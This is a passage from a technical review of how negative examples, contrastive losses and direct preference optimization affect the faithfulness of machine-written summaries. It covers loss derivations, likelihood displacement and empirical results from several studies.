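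The method changed 13.3 percent of BART's XSum summaries. An automatic question-answering check confirmed 25.6 percent of the answers in the changed summaries against the article, up from 22.5 percent. The human ratings given earlier improved far more. In that sample of changed summaries, the share rated faithful rose by about 36 percentage points. If the sample is typical, the method raised the share of faithful summaries among all of BART's XSum summaries by nearly 5 percentage points.

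The swaps also created new errors. Extrinsic errors in the sample fell from 71.7 to 9.2 percent, but intrinsic errors rose from 1.7 to 29.1 percent, because if the article does not contain the right answer, every replacement from the article is wrong. For example, BART had written that Helmut Kohl died at 87, which is true but was not in the article, and the ranker changed his age to 39.

Training the summarizer avoids this problem because the model can rewrite the whole sentence or leave out the age. But a ranker works with any summarizer and cannot harm the summaries it doesn't change.

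### Aiming negatives at particular facts

*CO2Sum* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) also addresses the penalty on correct tokens, by comparing probabilities only at the edited positions. If "letter" in a correct summary becomes "request" in the false one, the loss trains the model to give "letter" a higher probability than "request" and doesn't cover the rest of the sentence. A second loss trains the encoder, which reads the input, to bring the article's vector closer to that of the correct summary than to that of the false one.

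To create the negative examples, a small language model first identifies the words that carry the facts in a summary sentence. It deletes short spans from the sentence and selects the shortened version that best predicts what comes next in the article. The words left in that version are then replaced with similar words from the article, so the negative examples can include false verbs and objects as well as false names.

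The benefit depended heavily on the metric. On CNN/DailyMail, BART's score on QAGS, which uses questions generated from the summary, rose from 70.15 to 73.87, but its QuestEval score rose only from 30.68 to 30.73. Two other metrics, which compare facts extracted from the summary and the article, also improved. On XSum, ROUGE-L fell from 34.63 to 31.43, a larger drop than for any of Cao and Wang's contrastive models. Liu and colleagues report no human evaluation that could show whether the summaries were more faithful or just worse.

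On QAGS, limiting the decoder loss to the edited positions gave a score of 73.22, compared with 71.57 when it covered every position. Replacing the words the method selected gave 72.82, compared with 72.17 for replacing names and 70.72 for replacing random words. Lighter editing also worked better. The score fell from 73.22 with 15 percent of the words replaced to 71.43 with 30 percent and 69.79 with 40 percent, which was below ordinary training.

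Summaries of conversations contain different errors from summaries of news, because the summarizer has to keep track of who is speaking. In *CONFIT*, Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021) sorted errors in chat summaries into eight types: missing information, redundant information, wrong circumstances, wrong references to people, wrong negation, wrong objects, wrong tense and wrong modality, such as "is cancelled" for "may be cancelled". Missing information and wrong references made up about 45 percent of the errors.

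They then made negative examples for the common types of error. They imitated wrong references by swapping nouns within a summary, and missing information by deleting 30 percent of the sentences in a chat and having the model summarize the rest. These shortened-chat summaries may contain nothing false, so they teach completeness as well as faithfulness. They also added a loss that trains the model to recognize whether two pieces of the chat come from the same speaker.

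After contrastive training, BART's rate of wrong references in summaries of 100 chats fell from 37 to 17 percent, and its rate of missing information fell from 55 to 44 percent. The average faithfulness rating rose from 5.54 to 7.25 out of 10. Two other summarizers, PEGASUS and T5, also improved, although both made more errors about objects.

These are among the largest gains in human ratings from this period, but it isn't clear that the negative examples caused them. Tang and colleagues credit the speaker loss for the fall in wrong references, but they did not test the two losses separately. Six of the seven annotators had co-written the paper, though they could not see which model had produced each summary.

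In a smaller test on 20 meetings, ratings rose and BARTScore fell for all three models. BARTScore is an automatic measure based on the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source. BART's rate of wrong references fell from 35 to 30 percent, a difference of one meeting.

### Choosing negatives for scientific and clinical summaries

By 2023 there were many ways to make negative examples but little evidence about why some worked better than others. Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied this in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, using long summaries of chemistry papers, biomedical papers and hospital records. They kept the model and the loss fixed and varied only which texts went into the training sets.

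For each reference they made 60 negatives with different amounts of damage:

- 20 with noun phrases blanked out and refilled by a biomedical language model, half of them with 25 percent of the phrases blanked and half with 75 percent
- 20 with names and numbers swapped for others from the same source, at rates of 50 and 100 percent
- 20 with names and numbers swapped for others from the whole collection, at the same two rates

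The correct texts were the reference summary and five GPT-3 paraphrases of it. Only four summaries fit in memory at a time, so each training example used two correct texts and two negatives, chosen using nine selection rules.

Some rules used the metric margin, which is how much higher the correct texts scored for faithfulness than the negatives. Others used likelihood, the probability that the summarizer gave each text before contrastive training. "Hard" sets had the correct texts the model was least likely to write and the negatives it was most likely to write, and "easy" sets had the opposite.

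The table shows the gain in a combined score from three automatic faithfulness metrics, in standard deviations above ordinary training.

| Selection rule | Clinical | Chemistry | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| Average quality | 0.160 | 0.037 | 0.169 | 0.122 |
| Largest metric margin | 0.313 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.114 |
| Smallest metric margin | 0.297 | 0.112 | 0.039 | 0.149 |
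| Most varied wording | 0.290 | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.121 |
| Least varied wording | 0.315 | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.170 |
| Easy by likelihood | 0.177 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| Hard by likelihood | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.179 |
| Copied correct texts, reworded negatives | 0.278 | 0.046 | 0.067 | 0.131 |

Hard sets had the best average and easy sets the worst. Across the chemistry experiments, the gain correlated at −0.91 with the likelihood gap (how much more probable the correct texts were than the negatives before training). This makes sense because a model that already assigns a false summary low probability has little to learn from it.

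The rule did not hold on clinical records, where hard and easy sets performed practically equally and most other rules did much better than either. Adams and colleagues describe their findings as trends and do not claim causation, because choosing texts for one property also changes others.

The evidence on the amount of damage is indirect, because Adams and colleagues pooled summaries damaged at different rates and did not report a separate training run for each rate. Heavier damage lowered scores on one of their metrics, a classifier trained to check scientific claims. On chemistry papers, the references scored 0.76, summaries with refilled blanks scored 0.75 and 0.73 at the two levels of damage, and summaries with swaps scored 0.70 and 0.65. Swaps did more damage because they are random, whereas the language model often refills a blank sensibly. Sets with a small margin did better on average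 than sets with a large one, which suggests that severe damage is less useful.

On clinical records, that classifier gave the references a score of 0.52 and gave the same score to versions with every name and number swapped, so it did not distinguish correct summaries from thoroughly false ones. The clinical references themselves contain many unsupported statements, which makes the distinction harder. The average gain was largest on clinical records, but it is also the least trustworthy.

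Later evidence strengthens this doubt. In *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (Adams, 2024), experts who annotated hospital summaries found wrong claims and critical omissions even in text copied largely from the records, and existing metrics missed these errors.

Some human evidence comes from chemistry. Four of the study's authors, all with doctorates in chemistry-related fields, marked errors in abstracts generated for 25 papers. The model trained on hard sets averaged 1.90 errors per abstract, compared with 3.24 after ordinary training. Intrinsic errors fell from 2.00 to 1.10 and extrinsic errors from 1.24 to 0.81.

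The chemists also ranked its abstracts as slightly less relevant, with an average rank of 2.12 compared with 2.04 (1 is best, 3 is worst). Counting errors per abstract favors short abstracts, and across the experiments longer summaries had lower faithfulness scores (correlation −0.75).

Adams and colleagues suggest that relevance fell because the negatives resembled the reference more closely than GPT-3's paraphrases did. Swapping a few names to make a negative leaves most of the reference's wording in place, while paraphrasing changes much more of it. Training the model to move away from the negatives may therefore also have moved it away from the reference's wording and content.

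### Where the studies agree

Human judges found fewer errors in news summaries, chat summaries and chemistry abstracts when the models had been trained contrastively. This is the best-supported conclusion because it comes from three research groups and does not depend on automatic metrics. The size of the improvement is less certain, since the samples were small and authors did much of the judging in two of the three studies.

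The studies also suggest that negatives should be hard to tell from correct summaries. Light editing worked best for Liu and colleagues, and high-probability negatives worked best on average for Adams and colleagues. Several automatic metrics support this, but neither group had people compare summaries from models trained on hard and easy negatives. In the closest human evaluation, Cao and Wang compared using low-confidence outputs as negatives with using other articles' summaries. The low-confidence outputs, which are harder negatives, gave better results on XSum but made no difference on CNN/DailyMail.

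The ROUGE results are less consistent. Cao and Wang found lower scores on XSum, as did Liu and colleagues, but Tang and colleagues found higher scores on chats. A lower score on XSum is hard to interpret because most of its reference summaries contain unsupported content. As Chen and colleagues point out, a summarizer can raise its ROUGE score by reproducing those hallucinations.

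## What does preference training do with an injected error?

In direct preference optimization (DPO), an injected error affects the loss only through the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the false text. How much the model can learn from a preference pair therefore depends on where the edit falls in the sentence and how likely the model was to make that error.

### The loss and its gradient

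Call the prompt *x*, which for a summarizer is the passage plus the instruction. Call the chosen text *y*₁ and the rejected text *y*₂. The trained model gives a text the probability π(*y* | *x*), and the frozen reference model gives it π_ref(*y* | *x*). The margin *m* is:

> m = log [ π(y₁ | x) ÷ π(y₂ | x) ] − log [ π_ref(y₁ | x) ÷ π_ref(y₂ | x) ]

The loss for one pair is:

> L = −log σ(β m)

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference, and a smaller β lets the model move further away.

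Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived this loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* from an older method that trains a model to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference. The best model under that method multiplies the reference probability of each text by exp(reward ÷ β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β log(π ÷ π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two texts that answer the same prompt, so the difference is β*m* and no separate reward model is needed.

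The gradient shows how training changes the model's parameters, θ:

> ∇L = −β σ(−β m) [ ∇ log π(y₁ | x) − ∇ log π(y₂ | x) ]

Here ∇ is the vector of derivatives with respect to θ. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so it raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text. The factor σ(−β*m*) weights each pair and is large when the model ranks the two texts worse than the reference does. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, leaving out this weight could make the model degenerate.

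### Which words carry the signal

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, the correct sentence might be "Councillor Dana Reeve proposed closing the Harwick pool over the cost of repairs", and the entity-swapped version might replace Dana Reeve with Owen Pike. In this example, each word counts as one token.

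| Words | Text before them | What the gradient does |
|---|---|---|
| "Councillor" | The same in both | Cancels exactly |
| "Dana" and "Owen" | The same in both | Raises "Dana" and lowers "Owen" |
| "Reeve" and "Pike" | Different | Raises "Reeve" after "Dana" and lowers "Pike" after "Owen" |
| The other ten words | Different | Raises them after "Dana Reeve" and lowers them after "Owen Pike" |

Only one word cancels, because the last ten words are the same in both sentences but the model computes their probabilities from different beginnings. Training therefore also lowers the probability of "Pike" after "Owen", although Pike is the councillor's correct surname. If the edit came at the end, as when repairs cost £450,000 instead of £400,000, almost the whole sentence would cancel and the training signal would come from the figure. If a language model rewords the negative from the first word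 on, nothing cancels, and differences in style contribute to the gradient along with the error.

In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the term "gradient dilution" for the spread of the training signal over unimportant tokens. They trained models to extract labelled records from text, using negatives that differed from the correct record in one label, link or entry. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, plain DPO changed the score for broad labels on clinical communications by −5.1 to +3.4 points across six models. Adding a term that raises the probability of correct tokens the model is unsure of improved the score for all six, by 1.3 to 6.6 points. The results suggest that DPO can make poor use of near-identical pairs, although some of that gain may come from more training on correct tokens, and records are more rigid than summaries.

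### Every pair starts with the same weight

Preference training normally starts from a copy of the reference model. The two log-ratios in the margin are then equal, so the margin is zero and the weight is σ(0), or one half.

Suppose the model gives "Dana" a probability of 0.7 after "Councillor". If it gives "Owen" 0.2, the log-ratio at that word is 1.25. If it gives "Owen" 0.000001, the log-ratio is 13.46. But the reference model has the same log-ratio as the model in each case, and subtracting its log-ratio leaves zero. So an absurd error that the model would almost never make starts with the same weight as one it makes often.

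The weight changes only as the model moves away from the reference. With β at 0.1, it falls as follows:

| Margin | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.02 |

At a margin of 20, the chosen text has become about 485 million times more likely relative to the rejected one than it was at the start.

The weight on a pair can fall before the model ranks the pair correctly. If the model initially finds the false text 1,000 times more likely than the correct one, it needs a margin of 6.9 just to make the two equally likely, and by then the weight has already dropped to a third. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that DPO can fail to correct such rankings.

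### What an unlikely negative can contribute

A language model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. If training could adjust each score separately, the gradient at the swapped word would raise the score of "Dana", lower that of "Owen" by the same amount, and leave the others unchanged. The table shows the effect of a one-point change each way, using the same invented probabilities.

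| | "Owen" starts at 0.2 | "Owen" starts at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Dana" at the start | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| After raising the score of "Dana" | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| After also lowering the score of "Owen" | 0.916 | 0.864 |
| Most that removing "Owen" could free | 0.2 | 0.000001 |

The margin grows by 2 in both columns, so the loss falls by the same amount in each. But lowering "Owen" adds about 0.05 to the probability of "Dana" when "Owen" was a likely mistake, and less than a millionth when it was not. The model still learns from the pair with the unlikely negative, but nearly all of that learning comes from the correct sentence, which ordinary fine-tuning could have used just as well.

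A repair cost of "1974", from the number-swap rule, probably belongs in the right-hand column, while a councillor named in the passage is more likely to belong in the left-hand one. This fits Adams and colleagues' finding that, on average, contrastive training worked best with negatives the summarizer was already likely to write.

### Why the correct text can lose probability

DPO can lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected text, which Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. They showed this by training models on a single prompt to prefer one word over another as the answer. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability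 mostly moved to harmless variants such as "yes".

This can happen because a model cannot adjust each token's score separately. It computes a hidden vector from the text so far, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector and the token's output vector. Training the model to score "Dana" above "Owen" moves the hidden vector along the difference between their output vectors, which also changes the score of every other token whose output vector has a component in that direction.

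In an invented model with two-number vectors and only three possible names, the hidden vector starts at (2, 0.5). Training moves it by (0, 2), the difference between the vectors for "Dana" and "Owen".

| Name | Output vector | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | (3, 1) | 6.5 | 0.705 | 8.5 | 0.268 |
| Owen | (3, −1) | 5.5 | 0.260 | 3.5 | 0.002 |
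| Laura | (1, 3) | 3.5 | 0.035 | 9.5 | 0.730 |

The margin has grown by 4, so the loss has fallen. But the model now prefers "Laura", a name that is not in the passage. The vectors for "Dana" and "Owen" have the same first number, so it cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other, and what remains favors "Laura" more than "Dana". I chose these numbers to make the effect obvious, but an entity swap might be prone to it because the two names are of the same type, and tokens with similar uses tend to have similar vectors.

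The words after the swap can lose probability in another way. Suppose the model gives "proposed" a probability of 0.9 after "Councillor Dana Reeve" in the correct sentence and 0.3 after "Councillor Owen Pike" in the false one. Training raises the word's score in the correct sentence in proportion to 1 − 0.9, or 0.1, and lowers it in the false sentence in proportion to 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. Because the two sentences begin so similarly, some of the decrease can carry over to the correct one. If 80 percent does, the net change there is proportional to 0.1 − 0.56, or −0.46, and training would make "proposed" less likely in the correct sentence.

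*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) suggested that training on pairs that differ by only a few edits lowers the probability of the chosen text. Razin and colleagues tested this by sorting pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by edit distance, and found that the distance did not predict which pairs lowered that probability. But UltraFeedback's answers were written separately, so the test is weak evidence about pairs as similar as those made by swapping an entity.

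Razin and colleagues' own measure, the CHES score, did predict whether the probability of chosen texts would fall. It sums the hidden vectors across all positions in each text, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen text's sum. The probability of chosen texts fell most in the 512-pair subsets with the highest scores and rose in those with the lowest. For an entity swap, the two sums would be nearly equal, giving a score close to zero, which is the maximum when both sums have the same length. A longer rejected text can score higher. So although edit distance failed as a general predictor, Razin and colleagues' theory also gives reason to worry about near-identical pairs.

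Preference training meant to make models refuse unsafe requests instead reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The refusal was the preferred text in every training pair with one refusal and one harmful answer, but for more than 70 percent of the prompts, both texts were refusals.

### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another effect, called squeezing. When training lowers the probability of a rejected token that is already unlikely, the probability of the model's top choice rises, and most other tokens tend to lose probability. They prove that the top choice gains probability in a simple classifier. The effect is stronger when the rejected token is less likely and the model is more confident in its top choice.

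This can happen after the swapped word, where the false sentence has its own context. It does not happen at the swapped word itself in the simple calculation above, because "Dana" and "Owen" follow the same text and the upward push cancels the side effects of the downward one. Suppose that after "Councillor Owen Pike" the model gives the false verb "supported" a probability of 0.7, the correct verb "opposed" 0.3, and the rejected verb "proposed" 0.000001. In the classifier's equations, a downward push of strength 2 on "proposed" raises "supported" to 0.84 and lowers "opposed" to 0.16. Because "proposed" started with only a millionth of the probability, nearly all of the increase in "supported" came from "opposed".

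If "proposed" had started at 0.2, with "supported" at 0.56 and "opposed" at 0.24, the same push would have lowered "opposed" less, to 0.18. Squeezing does no harm when the model's top choice is correct, but the loss doesn't measure whether it is correct.

In experiments on small language models, Ren and Sutherland found that every kind of reply they tracked became less likely as DPO continued, including rewordings of the chosen replies. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the model's top choice at each position in the chosen reply, summed over positions, rose from −113 to −63. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for Pythia-410M, trained on human preferences between dialogue replies. The log-probability of rejected replies fell by 26.35 and that of chosen replies by 11.90, while that of the top choices rose by 5.85. The margin between chosen and rejected replies therefore grew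 by 14.45, even though the chosen replies became roughly 150,000 times less likely. These replies differed in much more than their facts, so the figures confirm the mechanism but don't show how large the effect would be for injected errors.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy for the falling likelihood of the chosen text is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on that text. In a toy case in *Rethinking DPO*, plain DPO drove the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected text to zero, and adding this loss prevented it. Pal and colleagues' variant, DPOP, kept the chosen probability from falling but did not raise it. Fodeh and colleagues apply the extra loss only to correct tokens whose probability is below a threshold.

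Another option is to drop the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of their refusal pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, and refusal rates rose more than with the added fine-tuning loss. The same filter could discard many minimal edits, which are useful because the two texts are so similar.

Some remedies change which tokens or pairs the training emphasizes. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves correct sentences in the rejected text out of the loss. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a constant from the margin when only the rejected text is false, so those pairs start with a weight above one half.

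To reduce squeezing, Ren and Sutherland first fine-tune the model on both the chosen and the rejected texts, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting replies to those from the usual procedure in 69 percent of comparisons, and Claude did in 60 percent. They tested this on dialogue. With injected errors, the method would first train the model to write false statements and then use DPO to train it to avoid them.

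On-policy negatives avoid that step because the model already gives them a reasonable probability. But *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that squeezing grows stronger as DPO makes the rejected text less likely, so on-policy negatives do not solve the problem permanently. *Gradient-Gated DPO* therefore limits the gradient from rejected text once its probability is very low. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to updates that grow fastest where the loss has the highest curvature, and uses an optimizer that counteracts this growth.

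### Facts that are not in the pairs

The loss covers only the statements in the two texts, so training affects other statements only because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Ren and Sutherland found that rewordings of rejected replies lost probability faster than rewordings of chosen replies, even though none of the rewordings appeared in training. Training on a pair about who proposed closing the pool can therefore change the probability of other wordings of the same claim.

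Preference training could also help with a new passage, where the correct name is different but the model can find it in the text. If the correct name in many pairs is the one the passage links to the action, training can strengthen the model's use of that link. It can equally strengthen a shortcut, such as preferring the first name mentioned.

Without a passage in the prompt, much less of what the model learns can carry over to other facts, because dates follow no pattern. A pair that prefers "The pool opened in 1974" to "The pool opened in 1980" does not teach the model what year the town's library opened. If the model has already learned that date, training might make it more likely to state it, much as Hamdan and Yuret argued that wrong answers brought out existing knowledge of science. If the date is in neither the model's weights nor the prompt, strengthening the model's preference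 for the correct pool date cannot supply it.

Even training on a correct fact can cause errors elsewhere. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on chosen replies alone, the reply to one question became more likely as an answer to other questions, which they suggest contributes to hallucination. Adding the ordinary loss to DPO may bring back some of that risk, so a model trained on the pool's date, 1974, could become more likely to give that date for the library too.

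## Do injected errors improve summaries by large language models?

Training on injected errors has made small language models slightly more faithful, but the evidence that it helps larger ones is weak. DPO on injected errors scored a little better than ordinary fine-tuning in models with fewer than two billion parameters, and about the same in models with three to eight billion. Other kinds of rejected summary have improved some larger models, though the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline.

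### Gains that shrink with size

Lakara and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase tested TrueBrief on four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. For each size, they compared the released model, a copy trained only on correct summaries (supervised fine-tuning), and a copy trained with DPO. Each DPO pair consisted of a correct summary and a version of it with changed names and figures and some added content.

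Their faithfulness score measures a summary's factual precision against the article, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract and check the claims. They also report a balanced score, because very short summaries do well on faithfulness alone. The balanced score averages faithfulness with GPT-4o's rating of how completely the summary covers the article.

| Parameters | Faithfulness: released | Faithfulness: fine-tuned | Faithfulness: DPO | Balanced: released | Balanced: fine-tuned | Balanced: DPO |
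|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

DPO's lead over fine-tuning in faithfulness falls from 0.04 to 0.02 and then to zero. Even the 0.04 lead is uncertain. A fuller version of the results, with standard deviations, gives the smallest model 0.74 ± 0.01 as released, 0.75 ± 0.00 after fine-tuning and 0.77 ± 0.04 after DPO, so the lead there is 0.02, half of DPO's standard deviation. The 1.5-billion model scores 0.84 ± 0.03 after fine-tuning and 0.86 ± 0.02 after DPO. In a smaller experiment on that model, varying β between 0.2 and 0.8 changed the score by up to 0.017.

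Lakara and colleagues conclude that DPO is most useful for small models, but part of this pattern may come from the metric. When they checked it on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked hallucinations in summaries, the 651 summaries without hallucinations averaged 0.97 and the 185 with hallucinations averaged 0.81. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.95 before any training, so it had almost no room to improve.

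Some errors also survived the training pipeline. A sample summary about a celebrity's settlement with a photographer says the celebrity apologized "during the handshake", but in the article the handshake came after the apology. The summary also mentions earlier settlements with photographers, but the article describes only one earlier settlement, with a man who had accused the celebrity of assault at a chiropractor's office.

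### Which errors helped, and how many

Lakara and colleagues varied the errors in the rejected summaries for the 0.5-billion model. Without any injected errors, its faithfulness score was 0.73.

| Errors in the rejected summaries | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Changed names, dates and figures | 0.71 |
| The same, plus unsupported content from rewriting one sentence | 0.77 |
| The same, plus unsupported content from rewriting at least half the sentences | 0.71 |
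| Changed names, dates and figures, with both light and heavy rewriting | 0.74 |

Changing only names, dates and figures did slightly worse than using no negatives. This is consistent with the concern that DPO handles near-identical pairs badly, but Lakara and colleagues do not report whether the correct summaries became less probable. They attribute the drop under heavy rewriting to differences in style. The best DPO result has a deviation of 0.04, so another run could easily change the order of these scores.

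The experiment also lacks a condition with unsupported content alone, so we cannot tell whether light rewriting would have produced the 0.77 without the changed names.

They then used three rejected summaries for every correct one, with one sentence rewritten in the first, half the sentences in the second and all of them in the third. One version of the loss combined the three log-ratios, another ranked the correct summary above all three rejected ones at once, and a third compared it with each rejected one separately. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.73 or 0.74 with these losses, compared with 0.77 with a single rejected summary. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they trained with only the first two losses, scored 0.84 and 0.85, compared with 0.86 with a single rejected summary.

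Lakara and colleagues summarize this as "less is more", but the quality of the extra rejected summaries may explain the result better than their number. Two of the three rejected summaries were heavily rewritten, and heavy rewriting had already lowered the score in the other experiment. Using three lightly rewritten summaries would have been a cleaner test.

### Negatives without an editor

Researchers can also make a model generate a poor summary to use as the rejected one. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) do this with two copies of one model. They fine-tune the first copy on half the training data and leave the second as it was. The two copies then generate rejected summaries for the other half together, one token at a time. Usually the fine-tuned copy generates the next token, given the source. With a fixed probability α, the other copy generates it, given only the summary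 so far.

For the Harwick passage, the fine-tuned copy might write "Councillor" and the other copy, which does not see the passage, might add "John". The fine-tuned copy then has to continue from "Councillor John". If α were 0.1, a 20-token summary would contain two tokens from the other copy on average, but about one summary in eight would contain none. Tokens from the other copy can also happen to be right. The procedure does not check the finished text, so some of the rejected summaries may be faithful.

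The final step is DPO, with the reference as the chosen text. Duong and colleagues tested the method on describing tables in words and on summarizing news, chats and medical research papers. They report that it improved faithfulness metrics by up to 14 percent over existing methods. They also asked GPT-4 and human judges to compare the outputs with those of a fine-tuned model, and SCOPE's win rate averaged 2.1 times that of the rival methods. The human judgements make this stronger evidence than most, although the ratio doesn't show how often SCOPE won, since win rates of 20 and 10 percent give the same ratio as 60 and 30 percent.

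One of their examples is the record of a 45-year-old man with a persistent cough who was diagnosed with pneumonia and treated with antibiotics. The record does not name the drug, so a model that writes "is given amoxicillin" is guessing. The guess is medically sensible, because doctors commonly prescribe amoxicillin for pneumonia, but a doctor who relied on the summary could believe that the patient had already taken it without trouble. A fact-checker with general medical knowledge might pass the sentence, so negative examples of this kind have to come from comparing the summary with the record.

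Duong and colleagues also found that contrastive methods developed for models with around 500 million parameters did not appear to work on larger ones. The results from BART and PEGASUS therefore cannot replace tests on large language models.

### Close pairs need accurate labels

*Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024) obtains both summaries from the same model by changing how it selects tokens. The chosen summary comes from beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable whole sequence, and the rejected one comes from random sampling. Earlier research had found beam search more faithful on average, so Choi and colleagues label every pair this way without checking individual pairs.

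For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they sampled at a temperature of 5. At that temperature, a token to which the model assigns 1,000 times the probability of another is only about four times more likely to appear. Many of the rejected summaries were probably close to nonsense, so GPT-J could have learned to reject them without detecting any factual errors.

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) instead pair summaries that are nearly the same. Each pair contains either the top two results of beam search, or one summary from beam search and one from greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. They then use two metrics to choose the better summary: SBERTScore, which compares the meaning of sentences in the summary and the source, and SummaC, which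 checks whether the source entails the summary. They discard a pair if the metrics disagree, which removed 27 to 37 percent of pairs.

The table gives results for BART trained on XSum with both ways of labelling. AlignScore is a trained model's estimate of how well the source supports a summary, shown here out of 100. BART scored 61.9 before preference training.

| How the other summary was made | Similarity of the pair | Beam search always chosen | Metrics choose |
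|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best beam result | 94.0 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 82.6 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Random sampling | 34.9 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

When the two summaries are very different, the crude rule is right often enough to help. When they are similar, it mislabels many pairs, and with greedy decoding it badly damaged the model. With accurate labels, by contrast, BART learned more from similar pairs than from very different ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that hard negatives work best in contrastive training. It also suggests that similarity alone did not cause TrueBrief's poor result with changed names.

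Using two metrics mattered more than discarding disputed pairs. Discarding them raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 settings and lowered it in the other five. AlignScore was not used for the labelling, but it is an entailment metric like SummaC, and both may miss the same errors. When ChatGPT judged overall quality, it preferred the summaries written before preference training in seven of eight comparisons. Ye and colleagues report no human judgements that could show which verdict is more accurate.

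### Teaching the model which words are wrong

In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained four models to avoid only the wrong words in a summary, whereas DPO penalizes a rejected summary as a whole. The models first summarized news articles and chats, and GPT-4o marked any words that the source did not support. The training set contained about 112,000 summaries.

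Their most reliable method is a version of unlikelihood training. It raises the probability of summaries in which GPT-4o found no errors and, in the other summaries, lowers the probability of the words marked as errors. Unlike Cao and Wang's version, it does not penalize the correct words in summaries that contain errors.

In one chat, Pam asks Robert to collect some balloons, and Robert tells her to text him the shop's address. A model fine-tuned only on faithful summaries wrote that Robert helped "by providing the address of the store". A name swap would not have produced this mistake, since every person and object in the summary is correct. After unlikelihood training, the model wrote that he had "requested the store's address".

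The table shows GPT-4o's average rating, from 1 to 5, of the summaries' consistency with the source. The first number in each cell is for fine-tuning on faithful summaries only, and the second is for unlikelihood training.

| Model | CNN/DailyMail | SAMSum (chats) | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 4.14 → 4.31 | 4.04 → 4.17 | 3.88 → 4.10 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 4.29 → 4.46 | 4.17 → 4.34 | 3.99 → 4.24 |
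| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 4.64 → 4.77 | 4.53 → 4.68 | 4.38 → 4.60 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.73 → 4.80 | 4.58 → 4.75 | 4.59 → 4.70 |

GPT-4o both marked the errors and rated the results, so the models may partly have learned to score well with GPT-4o. AlignScore also rose in all 12 cases, so this is less likely to explain the whole gain. Huang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that how reliably GPT-4o marks errors is an open question, and they did not compare their methods with DPO.

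They also trained a copy of the model on unfaithful summaries, measured how its weights changed, and moved the original model's weights in the opposite direction. On all three datasets, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rating and lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's.

When errors are injected into a text, their locations are known without further labelling. In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) used summaries from FAVA, a dataset of model-written text with injected errors. They attached a small classifier to an intermediate layer of each model and trained the classifier and adjustments to the model's weights together to predict whether each token was correct or corrupted. They then removed the classifier and used the adjusted model to write summaries.

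They tested the models on documents from 11 other datasets. A separate fact-checking model gave each sentence a score from 0 to 1.

| Model | Fine-tuning | DPO | Labels on each token | One label per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.851 | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.843 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.862 | 0.814 |
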